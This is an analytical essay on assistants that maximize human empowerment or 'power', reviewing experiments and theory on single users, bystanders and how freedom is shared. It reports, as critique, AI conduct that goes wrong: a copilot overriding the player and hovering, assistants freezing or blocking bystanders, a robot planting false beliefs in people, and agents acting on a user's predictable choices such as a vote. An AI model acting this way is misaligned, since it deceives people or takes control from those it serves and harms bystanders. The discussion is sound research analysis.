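Another solution is to give shortfalls a very large weight instead of absolute priority. Nussbaum would object that this allows a basic entitlement to be traded for enough of something else. That objection is serious when a government sets the weight for everyone, but weaker when a person sets it for herself. London and Heidari point out that people sometimes choose to live below a minimum they could reach, for example by working very long hours at a job that fulfils them. Maya may decide that an evening of opera is worth more to her than a little more mobility, but the assistant shouldn't make that decision for her.

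## From 2005: empowerment built into assistants and tested

Maya's assistant is imaginary, but researchers have tested real programs that try to increase a person's empowerment. The rule behind these programs was first proposed as a guide to a creature's own behavior. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, looked for one measure that could guide any animal or robot, whatever its body or task. They noticed that high-status chimpanzees have more choice of mates, and that players of the board game Reversi do well to keep many moves available. Their advice was "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

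One of their examples is a creature on an endless grid that can reach 61 squares in five moves, which gives it log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits of empowerment. A nearby box that it can't move can lower this to 5.86 bits by blocking its way, while one that it can push can raise it to 7.79, because the box's position then counts as well. Being able to push the box adds nothing if the creature can't perceive it.

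Klyubin and colleagues saw it as an advantage that the measure ignores the "meaning" of actions and states. That is reasonable for a creature that doesn't yet know what it will need. When it does know, such as when it is hungry, it can give up some options for food. An assistant that applies the rule to someone else can't make this exception, because it doesn't know what she wants and so can't tell when something matters more to her than keeping her options open.

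### From the robot's options to the person's

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) applied the measure to people. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots must not harm anyone, must obey orders, and must protect themselves. Salge and Polani argued that a real robot can't follow such laws without understanding words like "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute. They proposed three quantities the robot could calculate instead. The person's empowerment stands in for her safety, and the robot's own empowerment for its self-preservation. The influence of her actions on what the robot perceives stands in for obedience, because a robot that keeps this influence high stays within her reach and responds to her predictably.

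In one of their simulations, a person can't pass a laser beam, but the robot can safely block it with its body. Her empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, though only if she is close enough to walk past. It is low when the robot stands right beside her, because the robot is in her way. Nobody had to program the robot with rules about lasers or crowding people.

Salge and Polani did not offer this as a complete ethics for robots, and they pointed out two weaknesses. A robot that looks a few seconds ahead may stop a bullet, but it can't account for the benefits of a restriction that take years to appear, such as those of an environmental law. The designer's model of the person's senses also determines which of her abilities the robot protects. If the model includes only her position, the robot will protect her mobility but have no reason to keep quiet while she is on the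 phone.

### A person trapped by blocks

In 2020, Du and colleagues compared this approach with goal inference. A simulated person on a grid tried to walk straight to a goal, but blocks too heavy for her to move stood in the way. The assistant could move the blocks and watch her, but couldn't see the goal. The table gives the results of 100 trials in which she started in the centre with a block on each side.

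| Assistant | Trials in which she reached the goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers it from two candidates, neither of them correct | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it, with every square as a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximizes her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Empowerment was therefore reliable but slow, taking nearly twice as many steps as inference from a good list. Inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and neither moved until the trial ended after 1,000 steps. Inference without the true goal on its list still succeeded 92 per cent of the time when the person started in a corner, where only two blocks trapped her.

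The experiment shows that a wrong guess can be worse than no guess when nobody can correct it. A real person would probably have pointed at the block or complained. Du and colleagues sensibly suggested that the assistant infer the goal when it can and switch to empowerment when the person gets stuck.

### The copilot that hovered

Du and colleagues also ran what they believed was the first successful test of the idea with real people. In the video game Lunar Lander, a player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Twenty people each played 50 rounds with each of two automatic copilots, which could override the player's controls. The copilots could not see the flags. Both learned from a reward for landing in the right place, and one also received a small bonus for empowerment. Channel capacity was too slow to compute during play, so the bonus measured how widely the craft's final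 positions varied across ten random simulated flights.

Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with the bonus and 17 per cent without it. They found that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the lander at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the gain in control was uncertain because the copilot with the bonus steadied the craft but left them less control of the sideways thrusters.

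Part of this copilot's training reward was for landing at the flags, so it was not strictly goal-agnostic. The bonus also couldn't separate the player's power from the copilot's, because both steered the same craft. The study therefore shows that a small empowerment bonus improves an assistant trained for a known kind of task, but not that empowerment can replace the task reward.

A larger bonus made things worse because the copilot then tended to override the player and hover. A craft can reach many places from the air but not from the ground, so hovering kept the player's options open while preventing her from choosing the one she wanted.

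### Cannell and Byrnes on what people want

The AI researcher Jacob Cannell made a much larger claim for empowerment in 2022, in the essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. More knowledge, health, wealth and influence help with almost any long-term goal.
2. Evolution favoured creatures that reproduce, but no brain can plan every action by its effect on reproduction decades later. Creatures that seek empowerment do well enough without such plans.
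3. Much of what people value, including curiosity, status and even fun, therefore derives from empowerment. Sexual attraction, love and altruism are the main exceptions.
4. A safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values. It "simply needs to empower us."

Cannell added that the values furthest from empowerment are most likely to change as people change, so building a mistaken version of them into an AI could be disastrous.

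Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, replied that the third step could mean either that people want fun as a way of getting power or that evolution gave them a desire for fun because playful creatures ended up with more power. He accepted only the second reading, because children and animals play long before they could have any idea that it will be useful. He argued that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves, so an AI that aimed only to empower them would pursue different things for them than they want for themselves.

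Cannell answered that he mostly meant the second. But then the fourth step doesn't follow from the third, because evolution's reason for giving people a desire needn't be their reason for acting on it. If it did follow, we could also argue that a safe AI only needs to maximize the number of our descendants. Byrnes also seems right about suffering, since curing a dull ache does a person good even if it doesn't let her do anything more.

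Cannell can still rely on his first step, which doesn't depend on evolution. Power is useful for most long-term goals, but people eventually have to spend it. Cannell accepted that an assistant devoted purely to long-term empowerment would always advise against spending $100 on a good meal. He suggested using a learned model of human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term, which explains the "almost" in his title. An assistant that served what people have reason to value could make the same division, but it would then need the kind of model that the fourth step was meant to avoid.

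He also argued that if the fuel could run out and the pilot had years to live after landing, the hovering copilot would land, as long as it looked far enough ahead. An experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues, which the essay describes, gives him some support. In it, an assistant opened doors for another simulated agent without knowing its aims. When the assistant planned far enough ahead, it also moved out of the way of a tunnel that led to a reward. With a shorter horizon it blocked the tunnel, because the other agent would have few places to go once inside.

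Looking further ahead doesn't help with every commitment, however. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* mentions a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer choices about where to go on holiday. Parents may know that a child will limit their options for many years and want one anyway. An assistant with a longer horizon would count more of those lost choices. It might eventually also count what a grown-up child can do for its parents, but that would be a strange reason to approve of the decision.

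### A theorem about average reward

The same paper gives a mathematical version of the idea that power serves whatever a person wants. Write E for her effective empowerment, J for the average reward she gets across all the aims she might have, and β for how reliably she picks the better action. If distant effects count almost as much as near ones, the theorem gives

√E ≤ (β/e) J,

where e is about 2.718. High effective empowerment would therefore guarantee her a certain average reward. The proof has three main steps:

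1. In the long run, her actions carry no more information about future states than about her aims, because her aims are what connect the two.
2. Her actions can carry information about her aims only if those aims make her choose some actions more often than others.
3. An imperfect chooser favours an action strongly only if a lot of reward depends on it. So if her actions carry much information, she must be getting much reward.

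The third step seems to contain a slip. It relies on a limit that involves the most reward that could be at stake in a choice, but the paper substitutes the average reward she gets. Suppose one of two doors is worth 1 to her and the other 0, each is equally likely to be the good one, and β = 1. She picks the good door e/(e + 1) = 73 per cent of the time. Her choice carries 0.11 nats of information about which door is good (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but the inequality in that step allows at most (0.73/e)² = 0.07. The general idea still holds in a weaker form, since for a single choice of this kind with no negative rewards, the information can't exceed β times the average reward.

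It is also only a guaranteed minimum. One assistant might guarantee her an average reward of 0.3 and deliver 0.4, while a less empowering one guarantees 0.2 and delivers 0.8.

The theorem's most important assumption for freedom is about Irene's possible aims. It assumes that, apart from a constant, all ways of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the possible states of the world are equally likely. If Irene can be either in the garden or in the house with a panel of lights showing any of 1,024 patterns, the garden gets on average 1/1,025 of the reward, about 0.1%, and the light patterns share the rest.

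Heitzig and Potham openly adopt this neutrality among ends as an axiom. Anyone who thinks, like Taylor, Sen and Nussbaum, that some freedoms matter more than others must reject it. On their view, the theorem averages over people who are as likely to care most about one pattern of lights as about the garden, and hardly anyone is like that.

Effective empowerment (E) depends on what Irene does, so the lights won't count for much if she never touches them, but J still averages over aims that nobody has. According to the paper's appendix, the argument also works for other distributions of aims if one adds a correction term favouring the states that people are more likely to want. Someone has to supply that term, so an assistant that uses it relies on an estimate of what people want after all. Even a perfect estimate might give Irene's garden a low weight, since it would reflect what she wants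 and not what she has reason to value.

### Cooking with an imitation of a person

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also reports experiments comparing its method with the older one from Du and colleagues. The older method simulates many possible futures, which becomes harder as the world gets more complicated. The newer method learns from experience how much a person's actions reveal about later states. On the grid with two blocks, both methods eventually did about equally well. With more blocks, the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

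The researchers then used Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare dishes in an awkward kitchen. A program trained by imitation stood in for the person. The table gives the average reward in each of three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
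| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in every kitchen, but the methods it was compared with were weak. Reward inference did about as well as random moves in two kitchens and much worse in the third. The new method beat random moves by 21 to 40 per cent.

In Coordination Ring, the assistant waited for the simulated person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although another pot was nearly full. It followed the simulated person's lead even though finishing the fuller pot might have been quicker. This is close to what people hope for when they say that an assistant should leave them in charge.

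### Finishing the predictable part

In 2025, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applied effective empowerment to language models that suggest code. When a programmer writes predictable code, her typing has little influence on how the program turns out. The assistant should therefore write that part for her and stop where she has a decision to make.

To find these points, the researchers used a language model to estimate the probability of each successive piece of an existing program. They trained the assistant on the longest stretch whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4. The first three have a combined probability of 0.81, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.32. With a threshold of 0.8, about what the researchers used in their simulations, the assistant learns to write three pieces and leave the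 fourth to the programmer.

In those simulations, a second language model played the programmer. It solved competition problems almost three times as often, on average, with the new assistant as with one trained in the ordinary way. Eighteen people also tried the new assistant and an untrained one limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they would rather use the new one. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, against 6.2 per cent of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The new assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other, and they were about half as long. People may have preferred it largely because it interrupted them less, which is a real but modest benefit.

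Leaving a person the parts that are hard to predict works for code because the predictable parts are mostly routine. The paper suggests extending this method to agents that carry out an action whenever the user would predictably have taken it, which is much riskier. Effective empowerment undervalues what people do out of settled conviction. If a woman has voted for the same party for thirty years, such an agent might fill in her ballot because her vote is predictable, while leaving trivial but less predictable choices to her.

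Heitzig and Potham address mistakes instead, calculating how often a robot should ask for confirmation before it carries out an order. Their 2026 paper contains only theory, and they leave testing to later work. Suppose a person presses the wrong button one time in ten and the discount factor γ is 0.99. By their formula, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks her to confirm once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it should ask once. An experiment could test whether people feel more in control of such a robot or just nagged by it.

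### Success at a task someone else chose

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the task. A Lunar Lander player who chose to fly away instead of landing would have been using her freedom, but her flight would have counted as a failure. The scores suggest that empowerment makes an assistant more useful when goals are hard to guess, but they are not evidence that anyone became freer. The closest thing to a measure of autonomy was the survey of Lunar Lander players, which found no clear difference in how much control they felt they had.

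The coding study did ask people what they preferred, but the approval ratings that Sharma and colleagues analysed suggest that preference is also weak evidence of freedom.

A better test would let people choose their own aims and change them partway through. It would also take the assistant away after a month to see what they could still do, because an assistant that writes all the routine code might leave a beginner unable to write any. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) comes closer to testing this. When language models helped simulated students with problems, the models stepped in earlier and more often than human helpers and often gave away much of the solution. The paper names empowerment training as one possible remedy but does not test it.

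None of these experiments included anyone besides the person receiving help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies the effect on bystanders.

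## From one person to many: how freedom is shared when options conflict

G. A. Cohen imagined ten people in a room with one locked door. Whoever picks up the only key can open the door and leave, but the door lets just one person through and then closes for good. Nobody goes. Each of the ten is free to leave, because no one would stop the first person who tried, but they can't all leave, so Cohen called them collectively unfree.

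He meant the room to illustrate the position of workers under capitalism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, any worker may be free to escape by starting a business, but only because most of the others remain workers. An assistant that measures each person's options separately might miss this kind of unfreedom, and might also create it by helping one person get something that others then can't have.

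### Ten free people in a locked room

Schmidt (2023), in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, compares Cohen's room with one whose door stays open, so that all ten can walk out in turn. There is surely more freedom in the second room. But in both rooms, nobody would stop any given prisoner from leaving, so by that test the prisoners' individual freedom adds up to the same total. Either a group's unfreedom matters beyond the unfreedom of its members, or the usual negative account of individual freedom leaves something out.

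Schmidt thinks it leaves something out. Freedom matters because it is good for individual people, and Berlin warned about rulers who promote the freedom of some larger whole. Counting groups also poses a practical problem, because everyone belongs to many of them, such as the people who share their surname, and someone would have to decide which ones count. Ten prisoners can form 1,013 different groups of two or more. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could calculate any group's collective power from its collective goals, but a designer who did so would still have to choose which groups to count.

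One way to repair the individual account is to say that people are free to do something only if they could all do it at once. The philosopher John Gray objected that a telephone network would then make its subscribers unfree, since it can't connect them all at once. Matthew Kramer's theory instead holds that a prisoner in Cohen's room can leave only by trapping nine others, which is a worse option than simply leaving. Schmidt replies with a case in which nine of the prisoners are justly convicted and the tenth is innocent. The innocent prisoner would do no wrong by leaving and locking the others in, but she has to wait two hours before she may go, and during that time any of them could lock her in for life.

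Schmidt concludes that the prisoners are unfree because they dominate one another, in Philip Pettit's sense. A prisoner can remove the others' power over her only by leaving first, which would trap the other nine as she fears one of them will trap her. Telephone subscribers have no such power unless they act together, and they rarely do. One difficulty for this kind of answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that some group could interfere with almost anyone if its members coordinated. Republicans reply that a group dominates people only if its members know one another's intentions and have an obvious plan. Telephone subscribers don't meet these conditions, but a million AI assistants from one company easily could.

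### What the others might want

The economist Kaushik Basu raised a related problem for Sen in *Achievements, Capabilities and the Concept of Wellbeing* (1987). What one person can achieve depends on what others choose, so we can't draw up each person's capability set separately. Suppose Nora and Omar share a car and might want to drive in different directions on Saturday. If we list what each could do if the other stayed home, both lists include a trip, but only one of them can go. If we instead list only what each could do regardless of the other's choice, neither list includes a trip, even though one of them can go.

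Goal-attainment power avoids both lists by averaging over the goals that other people might have. In Cohen's room, suppose each prisoner is equally likely to want to be outside or inside, and everyone who wants to leave has the same chance of reaching the door first. A prisoner who wants to leave then succeeds about one time in five, while one who wants to stay always can. Ignoring delay and setting ζ = 2, a prisoner's power is log₂(1 + 0.2²) = 0.06 bits, compared with 1 bit in the room with the open door. Her empowerment, by contrast, is 1 bit in both rooms if the other nine in fact stay inside.

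An individual measure can therefore reflect collective unfreedom. This one does so roughly as a republican would want, because it takes into account what would happen if other people wanted something else. It also handles the telephone case sensibly, provided that making a call is only one of many things people might want to do. But the result depends on how the robot expects people to behave. If it predicted that the other nine would hold back out of solidarity, regardless of what they wanted, her power would rise to 1 bit even though any of them could still lock her in.

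### Four ways to share

Hillel Steiner argued in *Individual Liberty* (1975) that one person's gain in freedom is always another's loss. To do anything, a person needs the use of particular places and things. Anyone who stops her from using them controls them instead. The total amount of freedom in a society therefore never changes, and people can only share it differently.

This describes a plot of land or a seat on a train fairly well, but it seems too strong as a general law. If Omar blows up a bridge that he and Nora both used, she loses the freedom to cross it and he gains nothing. Even if the law held for freedom, the total an assistant measures could still change. A ramp on the bus gives Hugo more possible outings without taking any from other passengers, though Steiner would count this as a gain in ability, not freedom.

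How we share power matters more if the total can change. Suppose Nora, Omar and their housemate Priya have one assistant, which can follow any of three plans. The table shows how many bits of power each person would have under each plan.

| Plan | Nora | Omar | Priya | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone alike | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Concentrate on Nora | 10 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Help everyone, but unevenly | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |

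Maximizing the sum of freedom would mean concentrating on Nora. Strictly equal freedom would mean treating everyone alike, even though all three would have more power under the uneven plan. Defenders of equal freedom, such as Steiner and the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, would have to reject the uneven plan even if they sought the greatest freedom compatible with the same freedom for everyone. This problem would not arise if the total were constant, because nobody could gain without somebody else losing.

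Philippe Van Parijs would choose the uneven plan. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), he argued that institutions should first give as much real freedom as possible to those who have least, then to those who have the next least, and so on, and he used this rule to defend an unconditional basic income. Real freedom includes having the means to do what one might want. He also gave priority to secure rights and self-ownership, so the assistant could not make Nora work for Omar.

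If 2 bits counted as an adequate level, Nussbaum's threshold would rule out the plan that concentrates on Nora but would give no reason to prefer either of the other two. The comparison is artificial because bits don't measure whether Priya has enough food or company. A threshold also gives little guidance when the assistant can't bring everyone up to it.

### Bystanders on a grid

Most empowering assistants have followed the even simpler rule of helping the user and ignoring everyone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Claire Yang and colleagues at the University of Washington tested what this does to bystanders. A simulated user and bystander walked around a five-by-five grid, each heading for a goal that moved elsewhere once they reached it. An assistant that worked only for the user could move the boxes that blocked their way.

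Write J for the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over a whole run with less weight on later moments. The assistant disempowers the bystander if

J(with a reference assistant) − J(with the trained assistant) > 0.

The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each set of assistant abilities. They trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach a goal. They call the second approach goal inference, although that assistant could see the goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

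| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximization | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Chance could easily explain the differences between the two assistants in the first two rows, but not those in the last two. Both assistants faced the same layouts, so the assistant's objective must explain much of the harm. More ability did not always increase the harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an empowering assistant that can move any box gets in the bystander's way less often because it has more ways to help the user.

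The researchers also examined the layouts in which bystanders lost most. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them sometimes shoved boxes towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. One that could also pull sometimes built a narrow passage and waited inside it. The assistant that could freeze people froze the bystander when he tried to move near the user. They think the goal-inference assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowering assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop him.

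In another layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box where it was because the user never needed to go there. Steiner would not say that this assistant had made anyone unfree, since it did nothing. It counts as disempowering because it is compared with an assistant that acts at random and sometimes frees the bystander by luck. The choice of reference therefore implicitly settles a dispute about whether omissions count. It may also have lowered the figure of 27 per cent, because a random assistant that can freeze the bystander presumably sometimes does, which lowers the baseline against which his loss is measured.

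The percentages don't measure how much bystanders lost, because any loss counts under the definition. The simulated bystander could plan a route to its goal, but it couldn't complain or learn from being blocked. Real people would do both, though a patient in a hospital corridor may not be able to do much about a nurse's robot.

In a further test, an assistant maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The test used 110 new layouts in which people had to fetch a key before they could enter their goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced how often the user reached a goal. Yang and colleagues point out that nobody knows the correct weights for the two people, and that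 the assistant would need to know what every bystander can do.

### From each person's power to everyone's

Adding up bits is less indifferent to inequality than it looks. Someone with 3 bits has eight options and someone with 1 bit has two, so between them they have ten options and 4 bits. If each had five, they would have 4.64 bits. But the sum does not distinguish 3 and 1 from 2 and 2. Heitzig and Potham wanted a stronger preference for equality, and derived a formula for a whole population from axioms in four steps:

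1. Aggregate power P depends only on each person's goal-attainment power I_h, and not on who has it. It rises whenever anyone's power rises. People whose power is the same in two situations don't affect which of the two ranks higher. P then has the form F(Σ f(I_h)), where f and F are increasing functions.
2. Delaying every goal equally takes the same number of bits from everyone, and this must not change the ranking. The graph of f must therefore be a straight line, a curve that grows exponentially, or a curve that rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling.
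3. Adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing. Only the curve with a ceiling allows this, and the ceiling must be zero. Hence f(I) = −α2^(−ξI), with α and ξ positive.
4. If there is only one person, power over separate parts of her life adds up. F must then be a logarithm.

In bits, the result is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h).

With ξ = 1, powers of 3 and 1 bits score −log₂(1/8 + 1/2) = 0.68, while powers of 2 and 2 bits score −log₂(1/4 + 1/4) = 1. The assistant in the shared house would choose the uneven plan because it scores 2, compared with 0.42 for treating everyone alike and just under 0 for concentrating on Nora.

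Heitzig and Potham also require that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one count as an improvement, and they offer this as one way to complete the third step. But that step doesn't need the requirement, because the axiom about the all-powerful newcomer already rules out the other two curves. Anyone who accepts that axiom along with the others is therefore committed to an aversion to inequality. Someone who wants to maximize total freedom would reject it, because adding another very free person increases the total.

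The first step contains moral choices too. If it doesn't matter who has the power, the robot can't favour its own user over other people, or an innocent person over a wrongdoer. It can't favour taking turns either. Suppose Omar and Nora each have 3 bits on days with the car and 1 bit on days without it. P is 0.68 every day whoever has the car, so letting Omar keep it for good scores the same as alternating. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that combines each person's power over time before comparing people. This can favour alternating, but the two arrangements still tie when all its parameters are set to 1.

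Comparing people also makes the level of detail in the robot's model more important. If the model lists every chair in Omar's flat as a separate goal but treats Nora's flat as one place, Omar will look more powerful than he is, and the robot will help Nora first.

### One person's last choice

The parameter ξ determines how much inequality matters. As it approaches zero, the robot ranks situations by the sum of everyone's bits. As it grows, the robot comes closer to Van Parijs's rule and mainly considers the least powerful person. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham choose ξ = 1 because this value protects a person's last choice between two options. If Nora and Omar have 1 bit each, the sum inside the logarithm is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If Nora falls to 0 bits, her term alone is 1, so no gain for Omar can make up for her loss.

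The rule is more relaxed when people have many options. If Nora has 100 options and loses one, two more options for another person with 100 would make up for the loss, and so would five more for someone with 200.

Heitzig and Potham admit that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. A critic could point out that with ξ = 1 the robot would choose to raise someone from 0 bits to 0.1 over raising someone else from 4 bits to any level, since 1 − 2^(−0.1) = 0.067 is more than 1/16 = 0.063. If Priya were so ill that a year of the assistant's work could give her only 0.1 bits, the critic would think the year better spent on Omar.

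A defender of rights could object that the protection is too weak. In general, k other people's gains can't outweigh the loss of one person's last bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, this protects Nora against one other person's gains. If Omar and Priya also start with 1 bit each, the robot would take away her last choice to give them 3 bits each, because 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 is less than 3/2. Van Parijs and Nussbaum would oppose that trade.

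To protect her against the gains of 1,000 others, ξ would have to be about 10. But then the robot would choose to give a tenth of a bit of power to someone who has none over giving unlimited power to someone who has a fifth of a bit. No value of ξ satisfies both critics, because the same number governs what the robot may take from people and how it divides its help. A designer could separate the two by forbidding the robot to take a person's last options, however much others would gain, and giving it a milder preference for equality when it decides whom to help.

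Even a fair division may involve deceiving people. Heitzig and Potham expect that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them all reach their goals. To prevent a crush in Cohen's room with the open door, for example, it might tell each prisoner that the others wanted to stay. Raz's condition of independence from manipulation counts against this, even if everyone benefits equally. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for such false beliefs.

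### Who is on the list

All these rules assume a list of people. Questions of population ethics can arise even in a single household, although Heitzig and Potham say that these questions, and questions about who counts as human, are likely to arise in very large settings. Every additional person with finite power lowers P. Two parents with 4 bits each have a P of 3. If they have a baby who can do almost nothing yet, and so has about 0 bits, P falls to −0.17. A robot that could influence the parents' decision would have a strong reason to discourage them from having the baby, unless it gave enough weight to the power that the child might later bring them.

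Death raises the opposite problem. Heitzig and Potham's model has a fixed list of people, so someone who dies stays on it with about 0 bits, and her death counts as a loss. If a designer removed the dead from the list, every death would raise the score.

A long list of people who count also conflicts with the idea of a personal assistant. If everyone in the city counted equally, Hugo's assistant would often have to leave him to help a stranger with fewer options. Heitzig and Potham's alternative, a robot that serves its user as long as people's aggregate power doesn't fall, would avoid this. But aggregate power can stay level while one bystander loses and others gain. A separate limit for each bystander would prevent this, but it would forbid too much. For example, the assistant couldn't help Hugo take the bus's only wheelchair space, because nobody else could use it while he was there.

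A better comparison may be with what Hugo could fairly do without the assistant. If he may take the space, his assistant may book it for him. But an assistant whose goal is to keep his options open has a reason to book it every day, whether he travels or not. Yang and colleagues give a similar example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. If Hugo's assistant knew when he wanted to go out, it could leave the space free on other days. But it might not, because in Yang and colleagues' experiments the assistant that could see the user's goal disempowered bystanders more often. The objective of Hugo's assistant also needs to include the interests of the passenger left at the stop.
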